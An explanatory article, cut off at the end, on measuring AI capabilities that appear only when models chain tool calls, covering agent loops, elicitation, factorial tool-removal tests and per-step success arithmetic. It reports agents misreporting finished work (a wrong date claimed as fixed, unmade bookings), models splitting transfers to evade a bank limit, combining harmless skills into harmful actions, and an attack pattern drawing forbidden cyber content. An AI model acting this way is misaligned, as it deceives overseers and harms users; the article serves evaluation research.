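# Measuring and reporting AI capabilities that appear only when a model chains tool calls

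## What is a chain of tool calls, and what does it mean to elicit a capability?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, look up a customer or send a payment. Developers connect the model to outside programs, called tools, and let it use them one after another, so that what one tool returns can affect how the model uses the next. Some of an AI system's abilities appear only when it works this way. For example, a model that correctly answers every separate question about computer security may still be unable to carry out an attack from the first foothold to the last machine. Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups try to measure such abilities and report them in a form that others can judge.

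Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Decisions about how tightly to guard a new model rest on similar evidence. If the test setup stops a model halfway through a long sequence, the model gets the same zero as one that lacks the ability, and anyone who reads only the score will conclude that it lacks the ability too. The error can be large. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. It scored 95% after evaluators corrected the grading and the task descriptions and moved to a less restrictive setup. Anthropic does not report how much each change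 contributed, so the setup may account for only part of the gain.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software, chains tool calls. The model first receives a text prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool with the inputs it takes. It responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, for example to list the files in a folder. Software around the model runs the program and adds the output to the end of the prompt. The model then responds to the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it responds with a message and no tool call.

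A model running in such a loop is an agent. The harness is everything around the model that lets it act, including the prompts, tools, memory, and rules for retrying failed steps and for stopping. Many papers call this a "scaffold". Some also use the term "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks and grades them. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

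A run can end with the model's final message, but Kirgis and colleagues also list a step limit, a timeout and a cap on cost as ways for it to end. These limits, together with the number of attempts and the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), make up the budget of a test. If an agent runs out of budget at step 30, its evaluators learn what it can do in 30 steps but not what it could have done with more.

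Each tool result lengthens the prompt, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Codex therefore compacts the conversation when it passes a set length, replacing the accumulated record with a shorter one. The model can no longer use information that the shorter record leaves out unless it fetches that information again.

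### Four calls and a refund

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a water bottle. The shop's agent has four tools, similar to those in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark with a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Unlike this example, τ-bench puts the policy directly in the prompt. The refund terms below are made up.

| Call | What the model sends | What comes back |
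|---|---|---|
| Find the order | The customer's email address | Order number, item number, product type, price ($54.04), delivery date (40 days ago), card number on file |
| Read the refund policy | The product type | Full refund within 30 days of delivery, 90% after that |
| Compute the amount | 54.04 × 0.9 | 48.64 |
| Issue the refund | Order number, item number, card, $48.64 | Confirmation, and a changed record in the shop's database |

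When the request arrives, the model has an email address and a complaint. It needs the product type from the order record to pick the right policy. To set up the multiplication, it needs the price from the first call and the percentage from the second. For the last call, it needs details from the order and the amount from the calculator. However intelligent the model is, it cannot work out the missing facts by itself, because they are in a database that it can reach only through its tools.

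A model can skip ahead and guess. In tests of 2024 models, Yao and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-4o used a nonexistent order, user, product or item number in 0.46 calls per shop task, while one running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 2.08. The shop's software returns an error for these guesses, but it may accept a plausible one. If the model skips the policy and refunds the full $54.04, and the refund tool does not check the amount, the customer gets $5.40 too much.

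Some steps in a chain depend more than others on the information that came before them. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell by only 4.4 percentage points, because common sense could replace most of the shop's rules. On the airline tasks, where the baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, it fell by 22.4 points. So the presence of a tool result in the record of a run is weak evidence that the model needed it.

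A chain is a sequence of tool calls in which later calls depend on the results of earlier ones, so four unrelated lookups in a row are not a chain. A chained capability is an outcome that a system reaches through a chain but not through any single step or tool tested alone. For example, neither the calculator nor the policy tool can issue a refund by itself. The natural test of such a capability is end-to-end success, meaning whether the agent reached the final goal. Yao and colleagues check this mainly by comparing the shop's database at the end with the one correct final state. The agent's own account is not enough because, in Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

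### Why a simpler test can miss the capability

The simplest reason is a missing tool. Without the order lookup, even the best model fails the refund task. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that an agent with no loop, no tool and no memory cannot operate at all, though it presents this as a hypothesis still to be tested. Less severe gaps are also common. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by more than 10%.

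A model may also have every tool and still lack feedback. If a test required the model to write out all four refund calls before any of them ran, it would have to leave blanks for the order number and the amount. Even if the evaluator filled those in, the model couldn't notice that a call had failed. In the loop, an error such as "payment not found" goes back into the prompt, and the model can look up the customer's payment methods and try again. People work this way too, and few programmers would think it fair to have their skill judged on code they weren't allowed to run.

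The harness itself can also make a run fail. It may cut off part of the instructions, or stop at a step limit meant for shorter tasks. It may compact the record after the third call and lose the order number that the fourth one needs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a harness which preserves state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used questions for general-purpose assistants, found that the choice of harness alone moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

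These causes need different fixes. The final score does not show which one led to a failure, but the log can. A log is the full record of a run, including the inputs, the model's reasoning where available, the tool calls, the results and the grading. It may also show that the model had everything it needed and still got the task wrong. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed shop runs by GPT-4o and found that it usually chose the right kind of tool but often filled in the wrong details. In one case, the shop's policy allowed only one exchange per order, and the agent exchanged one item, which left the customer unable to exchange the other. Better tools might not have helped, since the rule was already in the prompt.

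### Elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by improving its prompts, tools, harness, training or budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute argues in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that evaluators who ignore the many ways to improve a model's performance after training risk underestimating what people could use the model to achieve.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses an older distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully showing it. Evaluators can observe only performance. If the agent issues the right refund by the intended means, the system plainly can do it in that setup. If it fails, a better setup might have changed the result, and the evaluator can rarely rule that out. A result under elicitation is therefore normally a lower bound on what the system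 can do.

An evaluator can give a model too much help. A harness could make the four refund calls in a fixed order and leave the model only to copy numbers from one to the next. The refund would go through, but most of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the harness. OpenAI's approach is to use the strongest *credible* setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. This standard is sensible but leaves a good deal to judgment, because a shop assistant and a well-funded criminal group could both count as capable users, and they would build different harnesses.

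### Three kinds of claim

The right setup also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different choice of harness for each. (OpenAI has a stake in the matter, since the evaluators it is advising test its models, and it asks them to use its own Codex as a minimum. The distinctions hold up regardless.)

To measure what a system can do under strong elicitation, an evaluator should fit the harness to the system and the task, and allow a generous budget. For the refund agent, this could mean rewriting the tool descriptions until the model stops misreading them. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure in this setting, because the score then doesn't measure the capability it is reported as measuring.

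Comparing systems instead requires keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and giving every model the same harness, or the same small set of harnesses, chosen in advance. OpenAI cites the example of METR, an independent evaluation group that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it reran models on the new setup so that differences in scores would still reflect differences between models. However, a common harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs, so a fair ranking can understate what every model on the list can do.

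To test a claim about the safeguards around a model, such as filters, monitors and blocking systems, evaluators put their elicitation effort into the attack. According to OpenAI, expert testers in the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cybersecurity content from the model across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn. A test with simple prompts could have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompts. Conversely, an attack with an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

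None of the three can be inferred from the others. A model that comes second in a fair comparison may come first when each developer tunes its own harness. A model that refuses a dangerous request with its safeguards in place may be able to carry it out once someone removes them.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All of this concerns capability, meaning whether a system can do something. Propensity is what the system tends to do when it has the choice. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It can produce the best allocation but regularly fails to because of this bias.

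They also express the difference mathematically. In the standard model of test performance, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Greater ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If u goes to infinity, the tendency can't be too strong, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

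The refund agent shows why both limits matter. If it is too cautious, it passes every case to a human colleague, and if it is too obliging, it refunds the customers who complain most. Either way, it may be able to make all four calls. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar problem on τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores for consistent success, but simulated customers who pushed for an exception got GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often. The researchers interpret this as a difference in readiness for deployment. It looks at least partly like a difference in propensity, although a poor understanding of the policy could produce the same pattern.

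In a capability test, a propensity can look like an inability. The clearest case is when a model refuses a task it could complete and the grader records a failure. Changing the harness may also affect capability and propensity differently. OpenAI's recommendations set propensity aside as unresolved, and warn that a harness that supports longer runs may also change which kinds of unintended behavior evaluators need to watch for.

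## How can a test show that a capability belongs to the chain and not to one step?

A correct refund alone does not show whether the shop's agent needed the order lookup, because the customer may have typed the order details into the request. To show that the capability belongs to the chain, an evaluator has to remove tools and test the same model on the same request.

### Four conditions and one number

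With two tools, A and B, this takes four conditions: neither tool, A only, B only, and both. The model, the request, the budget and the rest of the harness stay the same. Medical researchers use this layout to test two treatments at once. In a 2 × 2 factorial trial, as Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, describe it, patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. Their measure of how far the treatments interact carries over directly to success rates:

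I = S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none)

In the formula S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none), S(AB) is the success rate with both tools, S(A) and S(B) are the rates with one tool alone, and S(none) is the rate with no tools. S(A) and S(B) each include whatever the model achieves with no tools, so subtracting them removes that background twice, although S(AB) contains it only once. Adding S(none) puts one copy back. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains it as how much A helps when B is present minus how much A helps when B is absent.

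Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 0% of runs with neither tool, 0% with the lookup alone, 4% with the refund tool alone, through a few lucky guesses, and 80% with both. Then I is 80 − 0 − 4 + 0 = 76 percentage points, so almost all of the success depends on having both tools.

A positive *I* does not establish a chained capability by itself. Rates of 0%, 40%, 40% and 95% give an *I* of 15 points, but either tool alone would often be enough. *I* can also be negative for a very capable system. If two search engines each raise an agent's rate from 0% to 90%, and together raise it to 92%, *I* is −88 points because one engine can replace the other. Evaluators should therefore report all four rates next to *I*.

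Walter and Belo also warn that an interaction can appear on one scale and vanish on another. If the rates are 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%, I is 10 points, but there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale, since each tool doubles the success rate. Subtraction is usually the practical choice in tests of chained capabilities, because the single-tool rates are often zero and the multiplicative measure would then require dividing by zero. They add that factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions. Because I combines four uncertain rates, measuring it as precisely as a difference between two conditions takes about four times as many runs in total, if all four rates are about equally uncertain.

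The number of conditions also doubles with every tool, so the four-tool refund agent would need 16. A smaller design removes one tool at a time from the full set, which shows whether each tool is necessary but not what the smaller combinations can do. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps takes even less testing, but it only predicts the result of the whole chain. Some studies avoid the problem by keeping the number of tools small. For example, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examines when models call a single web-retrieval tool and excludes agents that choose among tools.

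Even with a full set of conditions, an agent may use both tools and succeed without passing anything from one to the other. To rule this out, the evaluator has to check the log for that transfer or require it in the scoring rule.

### Skills that do harm only together

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can use to carry out a kind of task. Each of their 150 cases pairs a discovery skill, which can only read, with an execution skill, which can change something such as an access permission, a device or a schedule. A run counts as a success only if the discovery skill finds a concrete target and the execution skill makes a change in the simulated environment that affects that target. A run doesn't count if the model calls both skills without this link or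 merely describes the harmful act.

Xie and colleagues ran every case five times on nine models with neither skill, with each skill alone, and with both skills. They tested the pair in two versions. In the neutral version, they describe the task in ordinary language and leave the model to connect the skills. In the explicit version, they ask the model to find the target and act on it, which checks whether the chain can work at all.

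All nine models scored 0% with neither skill and 0% with the discovery skill alone. They averaged 1.4% with the execution skill alone. With both skills, they averaged 33.6% in the neutral version, but scores varied greatly between models. Since two of the four rates are zero, I is the rate for both skills minus the rate for the execution skill alone.

| Model | Execution skill only | Both skills, neutral version | I (points) |
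|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 90.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 28.7 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 25.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

The single-skill results are weaker evidence than they look, because the scoring rule all but guarantees zeros in those conditions. A model with only the reading skill cannot change anything, and a model with only the execution skill has not discovered a target. The zeros confirm that the setup worked but show little about the models. A more demanding isolated test would give the model the target and only the execution skill. If the model then succeeded, an evaluator could say that the chain's contribution was finding the target.

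The bottom of the table is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.7% even in the explicit version. It is hard to believe that the model couldn't link two calls, since it scored 95% on CORE-Bench with a better setup. Xie and colleagues mention stronger resistance, which seems more likely, but the score can't settle the matter. They write the risk of a path as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q the probability that it then reaches the harmful state. The success rate measures the product, so a cautious model with a low a and an incompetent one with a low q can get the same score.

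All of this took place in mock environments, without the permission checks and clutter of a real system. However, *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025, since revised) also supports the general pattern. It reports that tool calls that each look harmless can together cause harm, with an average success rate of 91.2% across eight agents.

### How many pairs are risky, and which models act on them?

Xie and colleagues built their pairs to be harmful together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how often such pairs occur in a real collection. Their framework, SkillReact, counts combinations that could be harmful in principle and separately tests whether models act on some of them.

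The count used 1,520 skills downloaded from ClawHub, a public registry. Each skill's text and code was searched for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and starting programs. Ten combinations of these abilities counted as dangerous. For example, a skill that can read files and another that can send data could together leak private documents. Of the 1,520 skills, 651 had no dangerous combination on their own, and these form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of the pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had at least one dangerous combination.

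The search matches patterns in text, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" can produce a false match. Wang and colleagues audited 200 of the matches. Two language models labeled each one, and a person saw their labels before making the final decision. No second person checked those decisions. After weighting for how common each combination is, they estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. One pair can produce several matches, so the share of risky pairs may differ. Assuming the same rate holds for pairs, about 4% of all the pairs pose a real risk.

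To test models, Wang and colleagues put the text of real skill pairs into the prompt and directly asked the model to download a program and run it. They ran each of three pairs three times, for nine trials per model.

| Model | What the test recorded | Download and run | Download only | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tool calls | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tool calls | 0 | 8 | 1 |
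| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tool calls | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Text | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Text | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Text | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Text | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | Text | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Text | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The Claude models had tools and the other six could only reply in text, so the two groups shouldn't be ranked together. Even among the Claude models, the order depends on the test. In a different batch, which described abilities abstractly and covered three kinds of attack and three prompt styles, Sonnet 4.6 made forbidden tool calls in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 27.

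Wang and colleagues then ran the most important control here, giving the six text-only models the same request and changing only the skills in the prompt, with 18 trials per condition. The models complied in 17 trials with no skills, 12 with one skill from the dangerous pair, 11 with the other, 11 with both, and 12 with an unrelated pair. So the dangerous pair did not make the models more compliant.

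Yet the formula gives a positive I: 11 − 12 − 11 + 17 = 5 successes out of 18, or about 28 points. This happens because either skill alone reduced compliance, and adding the other reduced it little further. An evaluator who reported only I would be claiming a chain effect that is inconsistent with the four rates. The sample is also tiny. If the trials are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for I runs from −12 to +68 points, so the true value could well be zero.

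The 22.25% is the share of skill pairs in which a text search found certain abilities together, and most of the search's matches failed the audit. Wang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what their scanner can find. Reporting it as the share of pairs that agents will misuse would be a serious mistake. The tests of models measured how often a model complied with an explicit request, in a few trials on three chosen pairs. Neither number can replace the other, and multiplying them would not give a real-world rate of misuse. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to sample audited pairs at random and run agents on them with the kinds of request that users actually make.

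### The same words with and without tools

A simpler test compares a model with tools to the same model without them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. They used the same prompts and policies in runs with and without tools, and the tools were one for making transfers and one for writing to a file. The bank blocked forbidden transfers in half of the runs with tools and let them through in the other half. The experiment covered 1,500 runs on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B.

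With tools, Llama attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 63% of runs on plain requests and in 85% when the request presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rate rose from 0% to 76% across the same two kinds of request. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy, but Mistral gave such advice in 2% to 18% of runs for three of the five kinds of request, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models.

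In one example, the user asks to transfer $2,000. The model without tools replies that this exceeds the limit, while the model with tools makes two transfers of $1,000. The harm comes from the two transfers combined, but the second call does not need the result of the first, so this is not a chain in the sense used here.

Models cannot make forbidden transfers in the text-only runs because they have no transfer tool. The test therefore compares what a model says in text with what it does when it has tools. This comparison is still useful because it shows that a correct answer in text is poor evidence of how a model will behave with tools.

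The study's design also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that blocking explains the gap between attempted and completed forbidden transfers. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted these transfers in 82% of runs where the bank blocked them and completed them in 41% of runs where it didn't, so the lower figure comes from runs with no blocking. The study also covers only one task in one domain, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether the results hold in others, such as healthcare or cybersecurity.

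The bank experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing tools from the effect of acting through them. To separate the two, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, added a condition in which the model can see the tools but is told to answer in words. They tested eight models with public weights on harmful requests. A system prompt written for an agent, with no tools, made little difference. Visible tools lowered the refusal rate in all eight models, by 6.4 to 38.9 points even after the researchers removed the prompt's instruction to call them. With tools and an instruction to use them, the rate was 15.5 to 84.4 points lower than in ordinary conversation. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of requests in conversation, 55.1% with tools in view and 9.6% when told to act. The exact size of the drop is less certain than its direction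 because the scoring method also changed, from a model that judged text to software that looked for tool calls.

### New ability or new willingness?

In every design above, a fall in refusals can look like a new capability, because S counts successes and a success requires both ability and willingness. Adding a tool can raise I just by making the model more willing, without changing what it is able to do.

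In another experiment, Xie and colleagues asked five models to install a harmful skill, either directly or after a different skill had given it a favorable review. With the review, the average installation rate rose from 1.1% to 83.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0 of 401 installations to 401 of 401. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would see one of the largest chain effects on record, but the increase reflects a change in what the models were willing to do, because the review gave them no new means of installing anything.

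The opposite error is to treat inability as good judgment. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone-operating agents at moments when the next tap could cause harm, such as when a subscription page appears while the agent is trying to download a song. They recorded whether the agent took the safe action, took the unsafe action or did nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, but this figure combines the 19.0% in which it chose the safe action with the 71.5% in which it did nothing useful. If a later version became better at operating the screen, much of that apparent safety could disappear.

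Recording refusals separately from failed attempts helps distinguish unwillingness from inability, although deciding how to score refusals is a separate problem. Testing a harmless version of the task helps more, because a model that completes a chain for a harmless purpose but refuses the same chain for a harmful one has the ability. If the model fails at both, inability is the more likely explanation.

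Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) paired harmless and harmful tasks in this way in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* Across five models and three benchmarks, adding harmless skills raised success on the harmless tasks by 10.3 points on average. It also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount, from 43.1% to 53.4%.

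Zhang and colleagues also checked whether any extra text in the prompt would have the same effect. The rate was 39.1% with neutral text of the same length and 43.4% with randomly chosen skills, so the relevance of the skills mattered. The rate with neutral text was also 4 points lower than with no added text, similar to the SkillReact control, where every set of skills reduced compliance. An empty prompt is therefore an imperfect baseline, and an evaluator who adds a skill or a long tool description should fill the "neither" condition with neutral text of similar length.

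The content of the skills mattered too. Removing their step-by-step procedures lowered Qwen3-30B's rate of unsafe action by 7.7 to 19.4 points, depending on the benchmark. However, one of the study's examples suggests that the agent was already able to carry out such actions without the procedures. Asked to microwave a cellphone, an agent without skills recognizes the danger and refuses. With a harmless skill for operating appliances, it still recognizes the danger, but puts the phone in the microwave and turns it on. To claim that the skill gave the agent a new ability, an evaluator would have to show that the agent could not heat something harmless, such as a bowl of soup, without the skill.

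## Does success on each step predict success on the whole chain?

Removing tools shows whether a model needs the whole chain, but not how often it will complete it. Running long chains many times is expensive, and a less expensive alternative is to test each step separately and multiply the success rates. This calculation explains much of why chained capabilities can seem to appear suddenly, but it has underestimated agents' success on long chains in some tests and overestimated it in others.

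### From one step to thirty-two

Suppose a chain has n steps, the agent needs all of them, and it completes each one with probability p whatever happened earlier. Its chance of completing the first two steps is p × p, and its chance of completing all n is

S = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the four-call refund succeeds 66% of the time, and a 32-step chain about 3% of the time.

| Success per step | Success over 32 steps | Longest chain with at least a 50% success rate |
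|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps |

A rise in single-step accuracy from 90% to 98% looks like progress leveling off, but it raises success on 32-step chains from 3% to 52%. Anyone who saw only the chain scores could easily believe the model had acquired a new ability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about chain length. Once a model is already accurate, a small gain per step greatly extends the chains it can complete. Going from 98% to 99% halves the error rate and doubles the length of chain the model completes half the time, from 34 steps to 68.

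*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the probability of completing the whole chain when steps may differ in difficulty. The formula is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the probability of completing a step given that the agent has completed all the earlier ones. The formula pⁿ is the special case in which every q equals p.

This steepness also makes it hard to predict success on the chain from single-step tests. Suppose an evaluator tries a typical step 20 times and sees no failures. At 95% confidence, the step's true success rate could still be as low as 86%, in which case a 32-step chain would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.86³²). Twenty perfect trials are compatible with almost any success rate on the chain. The evaluator would need about 300 trials without a failure to be confident that the chain succeeds more than 70% of the time.

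### Repairing a failed step

Agents can also notice a mistake and try again. If an agent repairs a failed step with probability r, it completes the step either at the first attempt or by repair, so its effective rate is

p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.90 and r = 0.80, this is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98. The success rate on the 32-step chain rises from 3% to 52%, although the model's first attempts are no better. An evaluator who measures only first attempts on single steps will miss this improvement.

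To repair an error, the agent must notice it, correct it and check that the correction worked. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the last part went wrong. The benchmark has 106 office tasks in 23 business applications that the agent operates through a web browser. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an expense claim across three applications, and it dated a bill March 19 instead of March 20. At step 124 it noticed the mistake and planned to fix it. By step 165 it had ticked off the bill as finished, and at step 210 it reported that the bill had the right date, although the date in the database was still wrong.

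The run earned 16 of 20 points for partial progress but counted as a failure. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to a single wrong date, but the run failed two checks, and they describe only one of those as the agent's error. With the right date, the run might still have failed. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one mistake by the grader can fail a run, just as one by the agent can. If each of 20 checks independently had a 2% chance of wrongly failing, a perfect agent would score only 67%.

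*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents handled errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate the logs. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, so they could spread through most of the chain.

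The sample contains only failed runs, so we can't conclude from it that r is close to zero. If the agent repaired its mistake, the run would usually have succeeded and been excluded. To estimate r, researchers would also have to count errors in successful runs.

### A chain that did better than its parts predicted

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) test the formula unusually directly in *APIFlow-Bench* by building single tasks and chains from the same material. They generated 13 simulated worlds in which an agent works through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. Most worlds have a storyline of 20 segments. Each segment is both a separate "solo" task and the end of a chain that starts at the beginning of the story. Typical problems include an expired login, a rejected request and a list split across several pages. Nineteen models attempted every task five times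 in the same harness.

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the solo tasks, so the simple model predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-segment runs (0.949²⁰ ≈ 0.35). It passed 72.7%. The 90% interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, because there were only eleven worlds of that length, but even its lower end is above the prediction.

In two of the eleven worlds, no model passed any 20-segment run. The grader in both worlds checks steps that the instruction doesn't mention, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether this caused the failures. Without these two worlds, GPT-5.5's rate rises to 88.9%, and all 19 models average 74.4%, against a predicted 41.4%.

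The 41.4% prediction is more careful than the 35% one because Wan and colleagues calculated it separately for each model and world before averaging. If an agent passes 100% of segments in one world and 90% in another, averaging first gives 95%, and 0.95²⁰ is 36%. Calculating each world separately gives chain success rates of 100% and 12%, which average to 56%. Using one average for tasks of unequal difficulty may therefore explain part of any gap between pⁿ and the actual chain success rate, but here a gap of 33 points remains after the correction.

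Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is selective grading. A chain run has to get the final segment right, along with any earlier segments that later ones depend on, but it doesn't have to pass every check in the solo tasks. The second is real competence. A model that handles the early segments of a world tends to handle the later ones too, so its failures cluster in a few runs instead of occurring independently in each segment.

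There is good evidence that grading has at least some effect. Successful 20-segment runs in the nine remaining worlds used a median of 14 tool calls, so in a typical one the agent can't have made a separate call for each segment, and the n in pⁿ should be smaller than 20. At GPT-5.5's solo rate, six independent segments would give 73%, almost exactly its score over all eleven worlds. The calculation is very sensitive to how many steps a chain requires, but this match doesn't show that six is the right number.

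The failures also had little to do with chain length itself. Two of the nine worlds, with pass rates of 4.2% and 17.9%, accounted for 169 of the 219 failures. In the other seven, the models passed about 92% of 20-segment runs, nearly the same as their 93% on solo tasks. In most failed runs in the two difficult worlds, the model left the simulated system in the correct final state but then returned an answer that the grader rejected. A constant chance of failure at each step would not produce this pattern.

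To separate the two explanations, a researcher could first work out which earlier segments each chain requires and multiply the solo success rates of only those segments. If the new prediction matched the observed rate, selective grading would be enough to explain the gap. This would not need new runs, because the tasks and all the transcripts are public. If a gap remained, the researcher could start the model at a late segment from the correct state, with and without the record of its earlier calls. A higher success rate with the record would mean that the model had learned something useful from those calls, such as how a particular API reports errors, which it has no chance to learn in a solo test.

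### Joining desktop tasks

*APIFlow-Bench* gives the agent one compressed goal. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent two to four separate desktop tasks to complete in one session. *ChainWorld* joins tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark, into 347 sequences in which no task breaks the conditions for a later one. The agent receives all the tasks at once in the single-turn version and one at a time in the multi-turn version. Both versions have the same total budget of 75 steps per task.

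The published results can be used to check whether tasks in the same sequence fail independently. If they do, a model's expected success rate on a sequence is its success rate on individual tasks raised to the power of the sequence length. The predictions below average this expected rate over the 119 sequences of two tasks, 94 of three and 134 of four.

| Model and version | Individual tasks completed | Predicted full completion | Actual full completion |
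|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single-turn | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5, multi-turn | 63% | 26% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single-turn | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, multi-turn | 50% | 14% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5, single-turn | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Kimi 2.5, multi-turn | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single-turn | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, multi-turn | 23% | 2% | 2% |

The simple model does quite well here, though its predictions tend to be too low. However, the task success rates were measured inside the sequences, so the check doesn't show whether testing each task alone would have predicted the sequence results. Siu and colleagues show GPT-5.5's published OSWorld score for context but warn that it covers a different set of tasks. Many of the sequences also join tasks that are compatible but pass no result from one to the next, so not all of them are chains in the strict sense.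 That may be why the tasks succeed or fail almost independently.

The formula does worse when applied to each length separately. In the single-turn version, it predicts that GPT-5.5 will complete 24% of two-task sequences, 12% of three-task sequences and 6% of four-task sequences. The actual figures were 24%, 4% and 13%. Each model had only one run per sequence, and the mix of tasks differs between lengths, so Siu and colleagues are right not to conclude much from the rise at length four.

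GPT-5.5's full completion rate doubled when it received the tasks one at a time instead of all at once. Some of the gain may come from the grading. The multi-turn version scores each task as soon as the agent finishes it, so damage done later doesn't count. The single-turn version checks everything at the end.

### Why partial scores can mislead

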